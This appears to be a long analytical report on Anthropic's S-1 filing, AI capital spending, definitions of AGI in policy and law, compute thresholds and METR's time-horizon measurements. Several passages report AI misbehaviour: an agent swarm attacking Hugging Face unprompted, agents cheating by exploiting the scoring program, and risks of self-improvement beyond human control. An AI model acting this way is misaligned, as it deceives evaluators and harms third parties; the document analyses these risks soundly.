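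Recursive self-improvement matters more than any label to the business described in Anthropic's S-1 filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing's risk section treats the same process as a danger. CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, reports a warning that models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, quotes another warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

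Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic considers this probably too low. If the total covers the six years from 2026, it averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. An effect of that size would support several enormous companies but would hardly compare to the industrial revolution, so an investor can accept IDC's estimate without expecting transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Anthropic's view that the estimate is probably too low leaves that possibility open.

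### The investment argument

The case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI now has three premises:

1. AI will reach a certain level of ability by a certain date.
2. Customers will pay for that ability, and the companies that supply it will keep enough of the money.
3. Companies have to commit to chips and data centres today, because those who wait will not have the capacity when it matters.

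The premises can fail separately. Powerful AI could arrive on time but earn little if several companies built it at once and undercut one another's prices. It could also earn a great deal for companies that bought their chips later and for less.

A simple calculation tests the second premise. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which means spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. To recover that sum, they need enough revenue over the life of the assets, after paying the other costs of running them:

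Yearly revenue needed = capital spending ÷ (asset life in years × margin)

Here the margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the assets. If the assets last five years and the margin is 50%, the companies need $725 billion ÷ (5 × 0.5), or $290 billion a year in revenue, just to recover their money. The last column of the table adds a return of 10% a year, which investors might reasonably expect for a risky project.

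| Asset life | Margin | Yearly revenue to recover $725 billion | With a 10% yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 50% | $181 billion | $272 billion |
| 5 years | 50% | $290 billion | $383 billion |
| 5 years | 30% | $483 billion | $638 billion |
| 3 years | 50% | $483 billion | $583 billion |

The result depends heavily on these assumed asset lives and margins. Buildings last for decades, but a chip can become uneconomic within a few years if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. If the required return is left out, cutting the asset life from five years to three has the same effect as cutting the margin from 50% to 30%.

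For comparison, thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualised. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports, citing an unnamed Reuters source, that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion in October and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. This is hard to reconcile with an Axios report from late September that OpenAI was already near $70 billion. These annual figures are unaudited run rates, which scale revenue from a short period up to a full year. Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion, about half its run rate.

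Together the two companies earn $117 billion to $137 billion a year at current rates, which is 40% to 47% of the $290 billion in the five-year case. This comparison leaves out what the big four earn by using their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and by selling AI to other customers. It also counts OpenAI and Anthropic revenue that doesn't go to those four companies, and Anthropic in particular rents a great deal of computing power elsewhere. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the total would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing with part of what it receives from customers.

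The calculation also covers only one year's spending. If the four companies invested $725 billion every year, by the fifth year they would be paying off five sets of assets at once and would need $1.45 trillion of yearly revenue at a 50% margin. That is nearly two-fifths of IDC's estimate of AI's total economic impact in an average year, and customers need to keep some of that benefit to have a reason to buy.

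Growth could close the smaller gap quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third. If Anthropic and OpenAI both grew at that rate, their combined $117 billion would pass $290 billion in under three quarters. At 10% a quarter, that would take almost two and a half years. Either growth rate is possible without powerful AI, but a $1.45 trillion market would be much more plausible with it.

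Anthropic's contracts show what the third premise requires of a single company. thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The first figure works out at $45 billion to $64 billion a year, somewhat less than Anthropic's current run rate. The second, spread over the same period, comes to $80 billion to $114 billion a year, well above the run rate. Anthropic is therefore relying on further growth, though perhaps not an implausible amount.

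According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That alone is about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's run rate. In June, Amodei forecast that powerful AI would arrive between about mid-2027 and mid-2028. If it arrived in 2031 instead, Anthropic would have to pay for nearly all of this capacity with revenue from ordinary AI products.

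### Whether the definitions serve fundraising

Critics suspect that companies choose their definitions to attract money. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and notes Anthropic's admission that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. It also quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". An ambitious goal with no deadline is convenient for raising money, because investors can keep believing in it after a disappointing year.

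The evidence only partly supports this suspicion. Anthropic gave investors a more impressive description of powerful AI than it had given the White House, as one would expect if it were selling shares. But the prospectus also has 93 pages on risks, including the possible destruction of humanity. Some of this is routine legal protection, and warnings of great danger can make a product sound more powerful. But such warnings also invite regulation, which Anthropic lists among its risks, so they are an odd choice if its only aim is a high share price.

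OpenAI's history also counts against the simplest version of the objection. The company never declared AGI, even though for years an early declaration would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. After 2023, however, the profit test would have been an obstacle. Commercial interest probably affects which definition a company emphasises and when, but we can't infer from it whether the company will meet that definition.

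Investors can reply that revenue has grown faster than sceptics expected. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It moved from an adjusted operating loss of $1.8 billion to a profit of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion mostly reflects accounting charges, because the company's rising value increased what it owed on notes that convert into shares. thezvi quotes someone who had bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold during 2026. He had assumed the bet was lost, and even after the slower third quarter he gave himself only about a 30% chance of winning.

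This is good evidence that AI companies have something to sell. It is weaker support for claims about AGI, because customers are paying for what Claude can do now and would pay the same whether or not anyone called it powerful AI. Investors also seem to be pricing much more than the distant goal, since their valuations of Anthropic changed within weeks while the definition of powerful AI stayed the same. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November.

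Fast revenue growth at Anthropic also does not prove that the companies building data centres will recover their money. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, praised the listing as one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, but said his firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure.

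## Definitions of advanced AI in policy arguments and law

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and asked for policies to match. Such an argument combines a definition of what the AI will be able to do, a date, and an estimate of how long the government needs to prepare. If powerful AI is two years away and the power lines for it take five years to build, the government is already late, but it could wait to build them if the AI were fifteen years away. Many policies, including most of those Anthropic requested, are worth having in either case.

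### Which of Anthropic's requests depend on the date

| What Anthropic requested | Date attached | If powerful AI comes much later |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI | 2027 | The deadline loses most of its justification |
| Tighter export controls on chips | None | Weaker, because China has time to make its own chips |
| Government testing of AI for security risks | "Next 2-4 years" | Stands, because models already posed some risk |
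| Better protection of AI companies against theft and spying | None | Mostly stands, because models were already worth stealing |
| Much wider use of AI by federal agencies | None | Stands, because existing AI could do some of the work |
| Better statistics on AI and jobs | None | Stands, because the statistics cost little |

The energy request depends most on timing. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts, so its target would have been enough for ten such training runs at once, or for fewer runs with some power left to serve customers. Strictly, the need for this power depends on how fast computing grows, and powerful AI could arrive on time without the added capacity if someone found a much more efficient way to train models. But adding it so quickly makes sense mainly if something very valuable is about to arrive. With ten more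 years, the government could add the same capacity without rushing permits.

Anthropic gave no date for powerful AI when it recommended export controls, although their value depends on when it arrives. It wanted the US government to restrict the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and to reconsider a rule that let many countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Suppose such controls keep China three years behind until 2032, when Chinese companies learn to make equally good chips. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the United States gets it first, perhaps by three years. If it arrives in 2035, the controls may bring no lead and will have given China a reason to build up its chip industry. Controls could still be worthwhile for a different reason, to keep today's AI out of foreign weapons.

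The case for security testing depends little on the forecast. Anthropic had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help with parts of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the user's malicious purpose was clear, though Anthropic did not think R1 was a direct threat to national security. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to gather such evidence, and to make testing compulsory only if the evidence showed critical risks.

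A request that is worthwhile only if powerful AI arrives on time can be justified even at a low probability, provided it is cheap. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the benefit. A testing programme that costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage is worth funding if the probability is above 1%. A $100 billion building programme that would bring $200 billion needs a probability above 50%.

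By August 2026, Anthropic's *Policy* page gave the date for powerful AI only as "the next few years". Anthropic still called for testing, export controls and more energy there, though without the 2027 target. Its continued requests are consistent with most of them never having depended on the date.

### From transparency to a speed limit

In January 2026 Amodei was still emphasising chip controls, safety research and transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he explained that he had not asked for more because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real problems. He thought this reason for waiting no longer held after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of unknown security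 flaws in widely used software.

He now wanted binding rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would check the most advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The proposal was based on what AI could already do in June 2026. The forecast of powerful AI added urgency, because Congress can take several years to pass a law.

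Some of Amodei's other proposals do need powerful AI. He wanted long-term income support for a large part of the workforce only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, whereas insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs would be useful after any wave of automation. His foreign policy proposals rely even more on the forecast. He compared a country without powerful AI, or even three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and wanted democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

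*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet. That forecast, for roughly March to September 2027, does not require powerful AI, because a swarm that was good at hacking could do enormous damage without a Nobel laureate's grasp of biology.

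Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, while President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

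The belief that powerful AI is close can support opposite policies. In 2025 Anthropic used it to argue for building faster, and in 2026 Amodei used it to argue for slowing down. The two arguments are compatible if the United States first gains a lead and then uses some of it to work on safety, which is roughly Amodei's view. But his third step requires China's cooperation, and the chip controls he wants to keep give China a reason to refuse.

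Amodei's sequel appeared on 30 November. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new leading model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
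- Government agencies or licensed testers test the models, and regulators can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators stop the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

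The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human participation. Its effect depends on the words "much more capable", because a company that released many small improvements might never trigger the wait, even though its models could be far better after a year.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), which supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, the total would be 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because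 researchers could keep working with the previous model. Häggström's criticism is therefore fair for Anthropic's experiment but less so for the law. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another critic, thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that the rules would have much force, because he does not see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not satisfy on paper. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

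### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject Anthropic's framing of the question. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Hospitals and banks have similar reasons to change slowly.

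They argued in a second essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), that because no level of ability leads to sudden effects across the economy, an announcement that AGI had arrived would not tell a government or business what to do next. A nuclear test is different because everyone can see that it has happened and its military significance is immediate. On this view, planning around Anthropic's date would be a mistake even if the date was accurate.

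Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it. To stop AI-written scam emails, for example, they would rather improve email filters than try to build a model that never writes a persuasive email. They are wary of policies that concentrate control of AI, because those create single points of failure.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often start using AI long before their employers approve it, so slow institutions delay its use less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two further gaps that matter for policy. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, so recursive self-improvement can begin before hospitals and banks adopt AI. Attackers don't need institutional approval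 either, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm without any change in how the economy works. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders get better AI too, and Mythos Preview did find flaws that software companies could then fix, but this helps only if the companies fix them before someone else finds them.

The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. In a joint essay later that year, members of both camps agreed that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was to happen. They also agreed that governments should require more transparency and build their own expertise. Anthropic (2026) itself devoted half of its *Advanced AI Framework* to making society more resistant to biological and cyber attacks.

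Some US officials objected to the dates more directly. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that a model that could improve itself should have pulled ahead, but the leading models were all about equally good. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The similarity between models was reasonable evidence against a take-off in 2025, but not against one in 2027. The case for that similarity has also weakened. By September 2026 Alberto thought that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. That month Trump objected to a slowdown on the grounds that AI is too important to lose, which does not imply that advanced AI is far away.

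### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for capability

Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by not using the term AGI. No federal statute appears to make a company's duties depend on the term. Congress mentioned AGI in the defence authorisation act for 2026, but as a subject for a Pentagon committee to study.

A law that imposed new obligations on companies once they reached AGI would also give them an incentive to deny reaching it for as long as possible. Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI instead had an incentive to declare AGI early. Most definitions are loose enough that a company could keep denying it for years.

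Laws therefore use training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. A common approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

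California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei groups with California's law and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation. Such laws require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, which they can do without knowing whether their models are AGI.

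Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, combines the lower compute threshold with a test of size. A developer must have more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The results differ considerably for four imaginary developers:

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53's strictest duties | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
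| 2 × 10^25 calculations, $2 billion in AI revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^25 calculations, $50 million in revenue, $300 million on research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 calculations, no revenue, $3 billion on research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^24 calculations, $2 billion in AI revenue, expert help with biological weapons | Only if the Commission adds the model | Not covered | Not covered |

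Compute thresholds are useful because developers know the figure before training begins, and because compute is a fair guide to ability among models built at about the same time with similar methods. A revenue threshold exempts small companies from the paperwork, and a spending threshold covers well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet.

The last row shows that a compute threshold can miss worrying models, which is its main weakness. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. R1's further training added relatively little. One of Anthropic's main examples of a worrying model in 2025 would therefore fall well below the threshold it proposed in 2026. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that lawmakers may have to switch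 to a threshold based on capability. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 calculations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2029.

Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after training. A regulator who looked only at training compute would see no difference between Astra's two setups on ARC-AGI-3, although their scores were far apart.

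Amodei's November outline therefore favours thresholds based on capability over limits on compute. Such thresholds could cover small but dangerous models while exempting large but harmless ones. However, developers cannot fully test a model until they have trained it, and by then someone could already have stolen or misused it. Testers can also underestimate a model's capabilities if they use a poor harness. Amodei proposed no numbers and left the levels to an expert agency. A sensible law might use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what their developers may do, much as Anthropic's framework already does.

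### "Super intelligence" in the US government

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which defines it as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes spam filters. Federal documents therefore use one of researchers' narrowest terms for AI in one of the broadest senses.

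The order's stated reason was that the government's terminology should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities", as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* reports. Trump explained the choice of word more frankly, saying "Super is the best word of all and it's the simplest", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to adopt. Other laws rely on the existing definition, so if Congress replaced it with one that covered only systems better than people, those laws might stop applying to ordinary software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. Until Congress acts, the order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private companies.

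On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. None of these commitments depends on a model reaching a particular level of ability, so the accord doesn't need a definition of super intelligence. It is only morally binding on the companies that signed it and doesn't apply to other developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could meet it differently.

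The United States and China use different names for their new talks on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither name specifies a level of ability. This may do little harm at first, since two governments can report accidents to each other without agreeing on what superintelligence is, but they would need a definition if they ever agreed to limit it.

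Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders face the same problem with their bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar as wanting to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing a ban requires identifying a system before anyone finishes building it, but loss of control may become obvious only afterwards. The government's current definition would not help, because a ban that used it would also cover spam filters.

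## How the length of task an AI can complete is measured

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to work alone for hours, days or weeks. The closest thing to a test of that ability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this is not the time an AI can run unattended. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. It also found that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

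### From tasks to a curve

METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark covered that range, so Kwa and colleagues combined three. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest include those of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. Most of the tasks in between come from a collection called HCAST. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the harder tasks, writing a program that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without recording any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and METR's data give the task's length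 as 23 hours 37 minutes.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays people with relevant expertise to do them. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, these people earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody succeeded, METR estimates the time.

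The model then attempts each task several times, using software that gives it access to tools. It has no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so it fails only by submitting a wrong answer. A program scores the attempts to calculate a success rate for each task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

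Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. METR chooses the h and k that best fit the model's successes and failures, and reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an agent without review.

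A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes fails once for every four successes on 70-minute tasks, so (70 minutes ÷ 12 hours)^k must equal 1/4, which makes k about 0.595. For a task of 40 hours, a normal working week, (40 ÷ 12)^0.595 gives about 2.05 failures per success. The model's chance of completing a week-long task is therefore 1 ÷ 3.05, or about 33%, even though it fails a fifth of the tasks that take a person 70 minutes.

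A person who needs work done would rather know the 99% horizon, but it is nearly impossible to measure. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model cannot reach 99%. A few faulty tasks have little effect on the 50% horizon.

### Ord's constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human time, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

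Chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

This formula has no separate k, so the 50% horizon alone determines the chance of success at every task length. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 is 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task. The table compares this formula with the logistic curve from the example above.

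| Task length in human time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 160 hours | 18% | 0.01% |

METR's results tend to show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would produce. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes from that 50% figure. In February 2026 the gap was wider still for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%.

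A mixture of tasks could produce this gap even if Ord is right about how agents fail. A model might have a half-life of 5 hours on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half, perhaps because the first half contains more traps for AI. Ord's formula would hold exactly within each half, but over all the tasks together the 50% horizon would be about 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 3.4 hours. The 50% horizon would therefore be nearly five times the 80% horizon instead of three times.

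The choice between the curves matters most where there is the least data. For the 12-hour model, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, while a constant failure rate gives ten minutes. For tasks that take a person four weeks, the two curves differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Anyone who uses time horizons to predict how AI will do on month-long projects has to assume that one of these curves, or another, holds for tasks much longer than those METR has tested.

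### The series and its revisions

METR has revised its figures twice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task collection from 170 to 228, with more long tasks, and moved the tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because some were no longer available, some needed large changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

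Figures from before and after the correction therefore need separate columns. Those in the last column come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Metavert took from METR's data file in October.

| Model | Original tasks | Larger collection, before the March correction | Larger collection, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
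| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14 hours 30 minutes | 12 hours |

The January estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals, although GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half. Published figures for the same model can differ even on the original tasks. For o3, tdo quotes 92 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues give around 110 minutes. Differences of this size are too small to affect a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but they can change which of two rival models appears to be ahead.

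METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the best horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The result depends a good deal on the start date. In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth of 3.6-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in the revised series at roughly tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

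The March correction makes little difference, because a 20% cut undoes about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

### Where the tasks ran out

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails a good share of the longer tasks, and by early 2026 the best models failed too few of them. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build longer ones. According to Lee, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

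Such an interval makes it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, 14 months before Opus 4.6. Between the two models, horizons doubled every 3.4 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours, every 4.8 months if it was 5 hours, and every 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. A line through many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but the newest models affect its slope more than most because they lie at the end.

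Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's chart, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR leaves models above that limit out of the trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* does the same in its own projections. This avoids false precision, but the line cannot show whether the newest models are ahead of the trend or behind it.

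Cheating can also make an AI's horizon hard to measure. An agent can sometimes cheat by, for example, finding the program that scores it and producing whatever output earns a pass. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR gave three horizon values, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not consider the results robust.

How cheating is scored can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30.

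| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon, if k is 0.595 |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 66 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for an employer, who gets no usable work from an agent that fools the scoring program. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating would overstate ability if models cheat mostly on tasks they cannot solve, because the remaining attempts would be on easier tasks.

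### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published results from a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. The main figures come from press accounts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Neither Faisal's article nor *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a confidence interval for these figures.

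The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If so, someone who gives Astra a week's work should expect it to fail about half the time, even on work that resembles METR's tasks. The tasks it completes reliably would be much shorter. If its success rate falls as steeply with task length as in the worked example, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of just under four hours. Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours.

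A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. This falls between METR's January figures of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. The new result is therefore evidence that fast growth has continued, but not that it has sped up again. Both press accounts compare it with a doubling time of four months in METR's original chart, although the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months.

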